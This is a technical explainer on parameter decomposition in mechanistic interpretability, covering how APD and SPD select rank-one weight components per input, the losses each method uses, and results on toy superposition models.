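# Per-input selection of weight components in parameter decomposition (APD, SPD and VPD)

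## Why input-dependent computation is a problem for accounts based on weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. A trained network consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that stay the same whatever input it processes. Parameter decomposition rewrites the weights as a sum of simpler pieces and identifies, for each input, the few pieces on which the output depends. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced it with a more scalable method, SPD. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a revised version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD),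 to a small language model.

A network's weights are fixed, but what it computes with them changes from one input to the next. Different inputs switch off different parts of the network, and in a language model the input also determines which words information moves between. Even a well-organized list of the weights seems to leave this out. Selecting weight components for each input is an attempt to include it, and whether that works depends on what one thinks the list is missing.

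### Weights, activations and gates

The intermediate results at each layer of a network form a list of numbers, the activation vector x. The layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, a grid of numbers fixed by training, so each entry of the product Wx is a weighted sum of the entries of x. If layers did nothing else, a single matrix would describe the whole network's computation on every input, because multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying once by W₂W₁.

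Networks avoid this collapse by putting a nonlinear function between the matrices. The simplest is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU therefore acts as a gate on a neuron (one entry of the activation vector), passing its value to the next layer only when that value is positive.

Two neurons are enough to show the consequence. Take f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The first weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, which sends x₁ to the first neuron and x₂ to the second, and the output weights are (1, 1). Once an input has fixed the gates, what remains is a linear map, a pair of coefficients for x₁ and x₂:

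| Input (x₁, x₂) | First gate | Second gate | Effective map | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | open | closed | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | closed | open | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | open | open | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | closed | closed | (0, 0) | 0 |

The weights are identical in all four rows. No single linear map could replace the four, because coefficients (a, b) that were right on the first two inputs would have to satisfy both a − b = 1 and b − a = 1. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is (½, ½), also fails because it gives 0 on both inputs, where the network gives 1.

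In a larger network with one hidden layer, the effective map is W₂D(x)W₁, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed one. The model file stores W₁ and W₂ but not D(x), which the network computes for each input and which can take up to 2ⁿ forms for n neurons. Many language models use a smoother function than ReLU, such as GELU in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decompose. Their gates can be partly open, but the effective map still depends on the input.

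Anyone who knows the weights, and knows that the network applies max(0, z) between layers, can compute f on any input. But describing the weights as a sum of parts may not explain a computation that uses different parts for different inputs.

### Parameter space and rank-one matrices

All of a network's weights, written in one long row, form a single vector, which is a point in parameter space. The two-neuron network has four weights in its first matrix and two at its output, so it is the point (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) in a six-dimensional space. Braun and colleagues argue that a network's mechanisms should be vectors in this same space. The full parameter vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so vectors in between can do part of what the network does. Such a vector can have entries in any layer, so it can cover a computation spread over several neurons or layers.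 A parameter component is a vector of this kind, and the components sum to the network's weights.

Storing many vectors that are each as large as the whole model takes a lot of memory, so SPD and VPD use smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix and is a rank-one matrix, the outer product UVᵀ of two vectors. Applied to activations x, it gives U multiplied by the dot product V·x, which measures how far the activations point along V. In the field's shorthand, the subcomponent "reads" V and "writes" U. The explainer *making sense of parameter space decomposition* points out that this is a tight restriction, because the result lies along U whatever the input.

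Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in more than one way. For example, the 2 × 2 identity splits into one piece that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. It also splits into a piece that copies the part of the input along (1, 1) and a piece that copies the part along (1, −1). Both sums are exact, so choosing between them requires a criterion beyond adding up to the original matrix.

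### Why attention is harder

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) with one activation vector per position. Most of a transformer's matrices act on each position separately, but attention layers move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of analyzing attention layers.

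An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). Suppose first that a table A already gives the share of attention that each position i pays to each position j. The head computes a value vector W_V xⱼ from the activations xⱼ at each position j, mixes these vectors according to the shares in row i, multiplies the mixture by W_O, and adds the result to the activations at position i. W_V and W_O act only through their product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves.

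The shares come from the other two matrices. The head multiplies xᵢ by W_Q to get a query and xⱼ by W_K to get a key. Their dot product is the score xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores in each row into positive shares that add up to 1. The product W_QᵀW_K is the QK circuit, which sets how much one position attends to another.

An example with one-number activations shows how much attention depends on the input even when the weight is fixed. Suppose the QK circuit is the number 1, two earlier positions hold the values 1 and 0, and a later position holds the value 2. Ignoring the later position's attention to itself for simplicity, the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 0 = 0, which softmax turns into shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. Swapping the two earlier values swaps the shares, and so does keeping the earlier values as they were and changing the later one from 2 to −2.

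Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a transformer with only attention layers is run twice. The first run records the attention pattern of every head, and the second run keeps those patterns frozen. On the second run, the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) are a linear function of the input tokens. The attention patterns therefore play the same role as the gates D(x) in a ReLU network, since the rest of the computation is linear once they are fixed.

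But attention patterns are much harder to work with than a set of gates. In a ReLU network, a small change in the input usually leaves every gate unchanged, so one effective map holds over a region of inputs, whereas attention shares shift a little with almost any change in the activations used to compute them. Each score multiplies activations from one position by activations from another, and softmax then makes every share depend on all the competing scores. The table A also grows with the text, while the number of weights stays fixed. A passage of 512 tokens needs a 512-by-512 table for each head. From the second layer on, the queries and keys also contain information that earlier heads moved between positions, so the attention patterns in one layer help determine those in later layers.

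### Three forms of the objection

The objection that no account of the weights can describe the computation, because the computation depends on the input, combines three complaints that need different answers. A method could address one of them without addressing the others.

1. A fixed sum of weights gives no indication of which weights matter on a given input.
2. A fixed sum of weights does not explain how the input sets the gates and the attention pattern.
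3. Whatever does the selecting depends on the input and may lie outside the weights, in which case part of the explanation is no longer an account of the weights.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give the clearest published statement of Form 1 in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They observe that a weight matrix has many decompositions and that the weights alone do not determine which components correspond to mechanisms the model actually uses. Their remark concerns the model's behaviour over its whole range of inputs. If the weights do not determine which components the model uses over that range, they do not determine which ones it uses on a single input either.

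Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons why a weight can be idle, and both occur in the two-neuron network. On the input (0, 1), the piece that reads the first coordinate reads zero, because the activations are at right angles to its reading direction. On (−1, 1), the same piece reads −1, but the closed gate blocks it. In attention, *making sense of parameter space decomposition* notes, a query piece can also respond strongly and still have no effect if no key in the text matches it. In all of these cases, whether a weight is idle depends on the activations around it, so it can't be determined by inspecting the weight alone.

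Form 2 is familiar from research on attention, though researchers there mostly raise it against explanations that are not based on weights. An attention pattern is easy to display, and people often offer it as an explanation of what a model did. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) argues that the pattern leaves open the question "why did the model attend to this token?" Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, treat understanding why each head attends where it does as a crucial part of finding circuits. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, built a method to explain attention patterns through interactions between features, which are meaningful directions in a model's activations.

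The same question arises for ReLU gates, and a single neuron shows that it differs from form 1. For g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the input (−3, 1), the sum is −2, so the gate is closed and the output is 0. Deleting the weight on x₁ changes the output to 1, so that weight matters on this input. The output stays 0 if the weight on x₂ is deleted instead, so a correct list of what matters would include only the weight on x₁. The list would not show that this weight matters because it keeps the gate closed despite the positive second input. One could therefore answer form 1 correctly on every input and still not know how the gate works.

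Work by Elhage and colleagues is a good reply to the strongest version of form 2, the claim that weights can reveal nothing about how attention patterns arise. They multiplied out the QK and OV circuits of one-layer attention-only transformers and read behaviour directly off the resulting tables. They could even use the weights alone to predict mistakes that input-dependent attention would cause. A head stores "where to attend" and "what to predict" in separate tables, so one that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

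With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the model this way to understanding a large database. In a model with a second layer, the QK circuit no longer acts on the tokens alone, and the tables are less simple. I think the result refutes the claim that weights can't tell us anything about attention, but leaves open whether anyone can get a usable account of a realistic model this way.

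Form 3 is presented here as an argument because the closest points in the literature are warnings about technique. If a method marks the right pieces on every input, whatever produces the marks must use the input to do so. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* explains that VPD uses an auxiliary model, trained alongside the pieces, to predict how much each piece is needed. This model is not part of the network under study. If it does nontrivial computation, the explanation has moved some of the computation out of the weights and into a second network that nobody has explained.

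*making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes how this could go wrong, using the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A reasonable decomposition has two pieces, and most inputs need both. A misleading one has many pieces arranged around a circle, each copying one direction, and a selector that switches on only the piece pointing the same way as the input. This looks like an improvement because each input needs only one piece. The pieces can also be made to sum to the original matrix. Pieces for four directions spaced 45 degrees apart sum to twice the identity, so adding "filler" pieces that sum to minus the identity, which the selector never switches on, gives the correct total. The pieces then account for every weight, even though the selector computes the input's direction. SPD's random partial ablation is largely meant to prevent this.

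So a correct sum does not prevent form 3, which depends on whether the selector only identifies which pieces are idle or supplies something that the pieces lack. Definitions of a component also differ on this point. Cao and colleagues define a component as a reading direction, a writing direction and an input-dependent gate together, which makes the gate part of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues define it as a vector in parameter space, and treat the selector's output as a prediction about that vector that can be checked by running the network again.

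### Fixed components, varying selection

APD, SPD and VPD keep the components fixed and vary only which ones are selected. They write the network's parameter vector θ as a sum P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, then mark a few components as needed for each input (in VPD, for each token position). They test this selection by ablation, which means multiplying a component by a number below 1, its mask, and running the network again. In the strict version of the test, the output should stay nearly the same when the unneeded components take any masks between 0 and 1, in any combination. Braun and colleagues contend, for example, that a single vector in parameter space implements a network's knowledge that the sky is blue, even if it runs through many neurons and layers. Removing this vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

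The two-neuron network satisfies the proposal exactly. Its parameter vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which carries x₁ through the first neuron to the output, and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which carries x₂ through the second. On (1, −1), the second component's mask can take any value from 0 to 1 and the output remains 1. The same holds for the first component's mask on (−1, 1). Here the selected components are the ones whose neurons have open gates, and the four effective maps in the table come from two fixed vectors. This case is easy because each neuron belongs to only one component. In a trained language model, a neuron typically takes part in many computations, and whether the weights can still be split this cleanly is an empirical question.

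## How APD selects components with gradient attributions

In the two-neuron network, one can read the components off the weights and see which of them an input needs. This isn't possible in a trained network, so APD has to learn the components and also decide which ones to select for each input. It selects them without an auxiliary model, using the gradients of the target model (the trained network that APD decomposes) and a number k, chosen by the researchers, that sets how many components to keep.

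### What counts as a good decomposition

Braun and colleagues want a decomposition to be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithfulness means the components sum to the target model's weights. Minimality means each input needs as few components as possible to reproduce the model's output. Simplicity means each component has low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. The whole network taken as one component is faithful and minimal, but not simple. Splitting the network into single weights makes each component very simple, but almost every input then needs a huge number of them.

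The three aims come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here, the description records which components mattered on an input, and how much. Suppose there are C rank-one components and recording how much one of them mattered takes α bits. A list of all the components then takes Cα bits. A list of only those that mattered takes α + log₂C bits per entry, where the extra log₂C bits identify the component. With 1,024 components and 16 bits of precision, the full list takes 16,384 bits, and a list of ten components takes 260.

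The same bit count determines when two rank-one pieces should be one component. On an input that needs both pieces, they take 2α + 2log₂C bits as separate components but 2α + log₂C bits as a merged one, because one name then covers both. On an input that needs only one piece, the merged component takes α more bits than that piece would alone. With the numbers above, merging saves bits overall if inputs that need both pieces outnumber those that need just one by more than 1.6 to 1. A larger α favours smaller components, and at α = 0 everything merges back into the original network.

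The components therefore depend on the data as well as the weights. In episode 41 of his podcast, Filan (2025) asked Lee Sharkey, one of APD's inventors, whether APD would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one mechanism if they were always in use at the same time. Sharkey answered that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that separating two mechanisms requires inputs that use one without the other.

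The argument for penalizing rank is weaker than the argument for using few components. A reader of the APD announcement objected that the method computes a single score for each component, so recording that score should take the same number of bits whatever the component's rank. The team at Apollo Research that developed APD replied that they meant to record a score for every rank-one piece, but conceded that this part of the mathematics was still "kind of unsatisfying". One can still prefer low-rank components because they do less, but that preference for simplicity does not follow from description length.

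### One training step

APD starts with random components P₁, …, P_C and adjusts them over many batches of inputs. For each batch, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the target model on each input x.
2. For each of the model's d outputs, run a backward pass to get the gradient, which gives the rate at which that output changes as each weight changes.
3. Combine the gradients with each component to get its attribution, a score for how much it mattered on x.
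4. Select the components with the highest attributions.
5. Run the network again on x with only the selected components, added together, as its weights.
6. Compute the losses and run a final backward pass to update the components.

The attribution of component c is

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)² ],

where ∇fₒ(x) is the gradient of output o with respect to all the weights. The dot product estimates how much output o would change if one deleted the component. For a small enough change to the weights, fₒ(θ − P_c) is close to fₒ(θ) − ∇fₒ · P_c, and APD uses this approximation even though deleting a component may be a large change. Squaring, averaging over the outputs and taking the root turns the d estimates into one number that cannot be negative.

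APD then trains the components with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of all the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs of the two forward passes. It doesn't count components, because k already limits how many the second pass may use. Instead, it trains the selected components to reproduce the first pass's output on their own. This should also raise their attributions on similar inputs, so that APD selects them again.

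The simplicity loss is a substitute for rank, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly because rank takes only whole-number values. The loss penalizes the singular values of the selected components' matrices, each raised to a power p of at most 1. Singular values are the sizes of the rank-one pieces in a standard factorization of a matrix, and the matrix's rank is how many of them are nonzero. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the second pass to match the target model's hidden activations, because components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

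### Why k has to fit the data

Suppose a network multiplies its input by the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and APD has found the components diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), which copy the first and second coordinates. The gradient estimate is exact here, and a component's attribution is the length of its output divided by √2.

| Input | Attribution of diag(1, 0) | Attribution of diag(0, 1) | Output with the top one | Correct output |
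|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

With k = 1, the selection is right on the first two inputs. The third input, (1, 1), needs both components, so keeping only one loses half of the output. Training would then push the components away from a correct decomposition, for example by merging them into a single rank-two component that handles (1, 1) by itself.

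Setting k = 2 fixes the third row, but if most inputs look like (1, 0) or (0, 1), most inputs now get one more component than they need. Two copies of diag(½, 0) together reproduce the output on (1, 0) just as well as one diag(1, 0), so the minimality loss doesn't prevent one mechanism from splitting in two.

Batch top-k reduces the problem by applying the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of B inputs, APD ranks all the attributions together and keeps the kB largest. Suppose a batch contains (1, 0) twice, (0, 1) once and (1, 1) once. These inputs need five components between them, so with k = 1.25 APD selects exactly the right ones, two for (1, 1) and one for each of the others. But APD would also select five for a batch of four that contains (1, 1) twice, which needs six, and for one with no (1, 1), which needs only four. APD's selection for an input therefore depends partly on the other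 inputs in the batch, although the network's computation on that input does not.

Braun and colleagues ran into both errors in a network that computes 100 functions, with an average of one function active per input. They chose k = 1.28, which gave almost every batch enough components. The spare selections led APD to spread some functions over several components, and the error on those functions was large when only one component was allowed per input. Lowering k to 1 made this less common, but more components then computed two functions each. In the two-layer version of the network, restricting every component's matrices to rank one largely removed the trade-off, because a rank-one matrix had no room for a second function.

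### What the training losses do not check

Reproducing the output with only a few components is a weak test of whether the others are idle. Braun and colleagues give an example in which every component but the last is an expert network for some task, unrelated to how the target model works, and the last is whatever makes the components sum to the target model's parameters. One expert is enough for each task, yet the decomposition reveals nothing about the target model. To rule this out, they adopt the stricter ablation test, which requires the output to be reproduced under any masks on the unselected components. Running this test in full would take too much computation, so APD uses the attributions to estimate whether a decomposition would roughly pass.

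The attributions can fail to do so, as the misleading split of the identity matrix into four directional pieces plus filler shows. Suppose the inputs are unit vectors in those four directions, and the filler is 100 components, each equal to minus one-hundredth of the identity. On any of the four inputs, the matching component has an attribution of 0.71, its two nearest neighbours have 0.5, and each filler component has 0.007. With k = 1, APD selects the matching component and reproduces the output perfectly.

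This decomposition has zero faithfulness loss and zero minimality loss. It also has a lower simplicity loss than the identity matrix kept as one rank-two component, which is the desired answer if inputs generally use both dimensions. But it fails the stricter test, because on the input (1, 0), restoring the unselected diagonal component changes the output to (1.5, 0.5).

Gradient descent might never find such a solution, but the example matters because Apollo Research's reply to the worry about selectors depends on the stricter test. In the discussion under the announcement, Apollo argued that the function choosing the components can be arbitrarily elaborate as long as the unselected components pass that test, because the selection then can't do any useful computation of its own. APD's losses don't impose the test, so the argument is incomplete for APD.

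### Results on toy models

All of APD's experiments use small networks whose mechanisms the researchers believed they already knew. The first network is a toy model of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. It maps five input features to two dimensions with a matrix W, then maps them back to five with the transpose of W and applies a ReLU. Few features are active at once, and an input needs only the columns of W that belong to its active features. A correct decomposition therefore has one component per column. Singular value decomposition, the usual way of splitting a matrix, cannot find these five components because it splits a rank-two matrix into at most two pieces.

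APD found the columns in this model and in a larger one with 40 features and ten dimensions. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each column and its best-matching component, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. It averaged 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the large one. However, the components were too short, averaging 0.893 of the true length in the small model and 0.935 in the large one.

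The team suspects that this shrinkage comes from a conflict between the simplicity and minimality losses. The simplicity loss falls when there are fewer singular values, but also when they are smaller. With p = 1, as in the five-feature model, making a component 10 percent smaller lowers its penalty by 10 percent. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out, other components then have to supply the missing weight to keep the total correct. A shrunken component is therefore a sign that part of a mechanism has ended up in other components.

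The second experiment tests computation. A network with one layer of 50 neurons learns to approximate 100 functions, xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ, so neurons have to take part in several functions. Each input is nonzero with a probability of 1 percent. APD started with 130 components rather than 100 because some stop responding to any input during training. It learned a component for each function, and these components used largely the same neurons as the target model did for that function, again with some shrinkage.

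Braun and colleagues then checked the selection by ablating half of the components at random. The error usually rose only slightly when they spared the components for the active inputs, but it rose a lot when they ablated those too. This is the closest APD's experiments come to the stricter test, and it mostly supports the selection. However, some components also carried part of a second function, so ablating them caused large errors whenever that function was active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* later concluded that APD had also split the layer's output matrix wrongly.

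The third experiment divides the same 50 neurons between two layers. APD found components that span both layers, which methods that analyze one layer at a time could not find directly, but more of the components mixed two functions than in the one-layer network. Another test used a hand-coded network in which control bits switch four trigonometric functions on and off. APD approximately recovered the four mechanisms in a run that the paper describes as cherry-picked.

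In most of these experiments, an input feature corresponds to one mechanism, so finding the mechanisms is close to finding the features. Filan raised this concern, and Sharkey shared it. Sharkey suggested inserting a rotation or identity matrix into the middle of the superposition model, where every input would use the whole matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that APD failed to find the correct components in the identity version.

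### Why APD needed a successor

Memory is the most obvious obstacle to using APD on larger networks, because each component is as large as the network itself. For a model with 10 million weights, 10,000 components would mean storing 100 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this requirement grows with the square of the number of weights. APD also needs one backward pass per output, so a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens would need 50,000 passes for each attribution step. The paper suggests that a random-sampling technique might reduce this to one.

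Choosing k is a problem even in small networks. Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values of k that recovered the mechanisms they already knew were there. The values follow no obvious rule. In the five-feature model, an average input has 0.25 active features and k was 0.211. In the 40-feature model, the average is 2 and k was 1, while in the compressed computation network, the average is 1 and k was 1.28. The same search would be impossible in a real language model because nobody knows which mechanisms it should recover.

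*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* identifies another problem with a hard cutoff. The minimality loss only updates the selected components, so a component that APD wrongly left out gets no correction on that input. Braun and colleagues found that the weights given to the different losses affected APD's results even more than k did, and Apollo Research called the optimization "painfully brittle".

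The third problem is that a gradient measures the effect of a small change in the weights, while ablation is a large change. Suppose a component contains the part of a query matrix that produces the entire score of 10 that an attention head gives to one position, and the only other position has a score of 0. Softmax gives the first position a share of 0.99995. Deleting the component lowers the score to 0 and the share to 0.5. But softmax is almost flat at a score of 10, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.00045, about a thousandth of the real one. APD could therefore rank this component near the bottom even though the head's behaviour depends on it. When a ReLU is inactive, its gradient is zero, so the attribution can miss a component's effect completely.

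How often this happens in practice is less clear. Apollo Research reported that ablating components one at a time gave much the same attributions, although most of these trials used the hand-written network. A commenter on the announcement had seen similar agreement in transformers, especially with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path instead of measuring it at one point. Another replied that the saturated cases are the worrying ones, since a network may saturate where it has learned to do something reliably. The developers expected plain gradients to be inadequate for larger models or other architectures, and preferred to replace them by training the masks along with the components.

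### What APD claims about attention

Braun and colleagues describe APD as "architecture-agnostic". Any network has a parameter vector, so in theory the method applies to attention layers without modification. A component could also span several heads, which would help if a mechanism does not fit inside one. But even though attention weights can be written as a sum of components, APD might not select the right ones. One reason to doubt that it would is that its attributions are weak when the softmax saturates, as the paper acknowledges.

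The paper's experiments don't test the claim, because none of the networks it decomposes contains an attention layer. They are the superposition models and residual networks built from ordinary neuron layers, including the hand-written network. Apollo Research listed a transformer implementation as future work and expected that it might need to select different components at different token positions. As published, APD gives each component one attribution per input, so in a transformer it would either select a component for an entire passage of text or not select it at all.

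## How SPD selects components by random partial ablation

APD does not train on the strict ablation test, in which the unselected components may take any masks between 0 and 1. SPD trains on random samples of this test. At each step, it multiplies the components by random masks, with the widest range for those it treats as unneeded, and adjusts the decomposition if the output changes. The researchers had previously used an early version of this loss only to validate their decompositions. According to the acknowledgments of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's inventors, first suggested training on it.

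SPD also uses rank-one subcomponents UVᵀ, which are much smaller than APD's components, and a matrix can have more of them than its rank. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, an APD component covers all 100,000 weights of the two matrices, while a subcomponent of the 50 × 1,000 input matrix has 1,050 numbers, 50 for U and 1,000 for V.

SPD needs no simplicity loss because every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix. A mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers appears as a group of subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs. The researchers could identify these groups by eye in their toy models because they knew roughly what to expect.

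### What causal importance means

For each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far one may ablate it. Its mask is

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. At r = 1 the subcomponent keeps its full strength, and at r = 0 its mask falls to g, the lowest value allowed. A subcomponent with g = 0.8 can therefore lose at most a fifth of its strength. One with g = 1 stays whole, and one with g = 0 can take any mask.

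Each subcomponent has its own r. The definition requires

f(x | W′(r)) ≈ f(x | W) for every r,

where W′(r) stands for all the network's matrices after masking. So the output has to survive cases where some unimportant subcomponents are missing, others are at half strength and the rest are intact, in every layer at once.

A neuron with a closed gate shows why the definition says "for every r". Suppose a ReLU neuron receives −2 from subcomponent A and +1 from subcomponent B. The total is −1, so the output is 0. All gradients through the neuron are 0 as well, and APD would give both pieces an attribution of 0. Deleting both pieces at once doesn't reveal a problem either:

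| Mask on A | Mask on B | Total input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, removing A while keeping B intact opens the gate and changes the output to 1. In general, the output is ReLU(m_B − 2m_A), which is largest when m_B is 1 and m_A is as low as A's importance allows. In that case, the output stays at 0 only if m_A is at least 0.5, so the definition requires g = 0.5 for A and g = 0 for B.

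Bushnaq and colleagues describe a related case where two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Deleting only one of them changes the output, so both count as important, even though deleting both together changes nothing. In the closed-gate example, only A counts as important, because a ReLU outputs zero when the total is negative and lets a positive total through.

Redundancy causes a different difficulty, because the definition alone does not determine the importances of redundant subcomponents. Suppose the output is min(1, m₁ + m₂), so either subcomponent alone can produce the correct value of 1. The requirement holds whenever g₁ + g₂ is at least 1, which allows importances of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). Under (1, 0), the first subcomponent counts as important even though deleting it has no effect while the second remains at full strength.

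*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges this gap between causal importance and ordinary causal dependence, and connects it to evidence that networks can compensate for damage to one part. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) also caution that ablations are "not truly causal" because of interactions within the model.

### The four losses

It is impossible to run the network for every r, so SPD samples. It trains the subcomponents together with the causal importance function, which predicts each g from the target model's activations. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

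1. The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, with subcomponents in place of full components.
2. The stochastic reconstruction loss draws every r uniformly from 0 to 1, runs the network with the resulting masks, and measures how far the output moves from the target model's.
3. The layerwise reconstruction loss does the same with one matrix at a time, leaving all the others at their original weights.
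4. The importance minimality loss adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive power p.

SPD includes the layerwise loss because randomly masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal. If the subcomponents sum to the original weights, masking only one matrix is the same as drawing r = 1 in all the others, so the extra loss should barely change which decomposition is best. The researchers found one random draw per step was enough. With one draw, a training step for a network with L decomposed matrices takes one ordinary forward pass and L + 1 masked ones, regardless of how many outputs the network has, whereas APD needed a backward pass for each output.

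Without the fourth loss, the causal importance function could set g = 1 for every subcomponent on every input. All masks would then equal 1, nothing would be ablated, and the reconstruction losses would be zero as long as the subcomponents summed to the original weights. The fourth loss discourages this by penalizing high values of g. The reconstruction losses push g up wherever ablation damages the output, so g should stay high only where the network needs the subcomponent.

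This penalty also discourages a kind of splitting that APD's minimality loss allowed. Two copies of diag(½, 0) reproduce the output as well as one diag(1, 0), but under SPD the output depends on both halves, so both get an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles for any p. A penalty on activations with p = 2 would instead favor splitting, because replacing an activation of 1 with two of ½ reduces the penalty from 1 to 2 × (½)², or ½. The choice of p still matters for redundant subcomponents. Importances of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same penalty at p = 1, but at p = 2 the second pair gives half the penalty of the first.

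### What random masks can detect

Unlike APD, SPD can correct a subcomponent it has wrongly excluded. A subcomponent with g = 0 usually has a mask above 0, so training can still adjust it. Christensen and Smith give this as one of two purposes of the random sampling. The other is to make g a lower bound on how active a subcomponent can be without a significant change in the output.

Suppose that, for the closed-gate neuron, the causal importance function wrongly gives both A and B an importance of 0. The gate then opens whenever B's mask is more than twice A's, which happens in a quarter of random draws. In those draws the gradient is no longer 0, so training can correct the error by raising A's importance. A's mask changes by 1 − r for each unit of change in its importance g, so the draws that ablate A most severely also have the most influence on g.

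Averaged over all draws, the squared error is

∫₀¹ ∫₀^(b/2) (b − 2a)² da db = 1/24,

or about 0.04. The worst combination, with A at 0 and B at 1, has a squared error of 1, which is 24 times as large. Random masks rarely come close to that corner, so a small penalty can outweigh the errors there. If the only losses were the stochastic reconstruction loss and a penalty of 0.003 × g, A's importance would settle at about 0.41 instead of 0.5, and the worst allowed masks would still produce an output of 0.18. VPD later added masks chosen to do as much damage as possible.

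Christensen and Smith also train with every mask exactly equal to its g, which gives a less noisy signal. That would not help here, because an importance of 0 for both pieces would delete A and B together, and the output would still be 0, which is correct.

Random masks penalize the misleading split of the 2 × 2 identity matrix into four directional pieces plus filler, which APD's losses did not rule out. In a rank-one version, the filler consists of diag(−1, 0) and diag(0, −1). If SPD gives the matching piece an importance of 1 and every other component, including the filler, an importance of 0, random masks produce a mean squared error of 1/12 on each of the four inputs.

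Removing this error would require an importance of 1 for every piece that affects the output, which is four pieces on a horizontal or vertical input and five on a diagonal one. An elaborate selector therefore gains nothing by choosing one direction, because the other pieces have to stay on too. The plain split into diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) needs at most two pieces, so its penalty is lower.

### Superposition models and the hidden identity matrix

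The first experiments reuse APD's two toy models of superposition. The researchers then put an identity matrix in the middle of each model, a test that Sharkey had suggested. The matrix doesn't change the computation, but every active feature has to pass through it.

The table below compares the learned pieces with the true columns of the weight matrix W, using the same two measures as for APD. A perfect decomposition would score 1 on both.

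| Model | APD similarity | APD length | SPD similarity | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD nearly eliminates the shrinkage because its penalty applies to the importances rather than to the size of the weights. In the five-feature model, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five became the columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

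An idealized five-feature model shows why the network doesn't need the other columns when one feature is active. The columns form a regular pentagon, each with length 1.2, and every output has a bias of −0.45. If only the first feature is on, with value 1, its own output is 1. Before the bias, its two neighbours receive 0.45 and the two farther features receive −1.17. Multiplying the subcomponents of these four features by a mask m between 0 and 1 changes these values to 0.45m and −1.17m, which never exceed 0.45. The bias therefore keeps all four outputs at zero under every mask.

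SPD does not ablate biases, so the other four subcomponents can have an importance of 0. In the closed-gate neuron, by contrast, another subcomponent held the gate shut, which is why A was important.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* says a piece can be ablated safely if its input direction is absent or a later step removes its effect. Neither condition holds for the identity matrix. In the five-feature model, its two dimensions carry all five features, and almost every active feature has some value along both. SPD found exactly two subcomponents of noticeable size for the identity matrix in this model, and ten in the larger one. They were important on nearly every input and summed to the identity.

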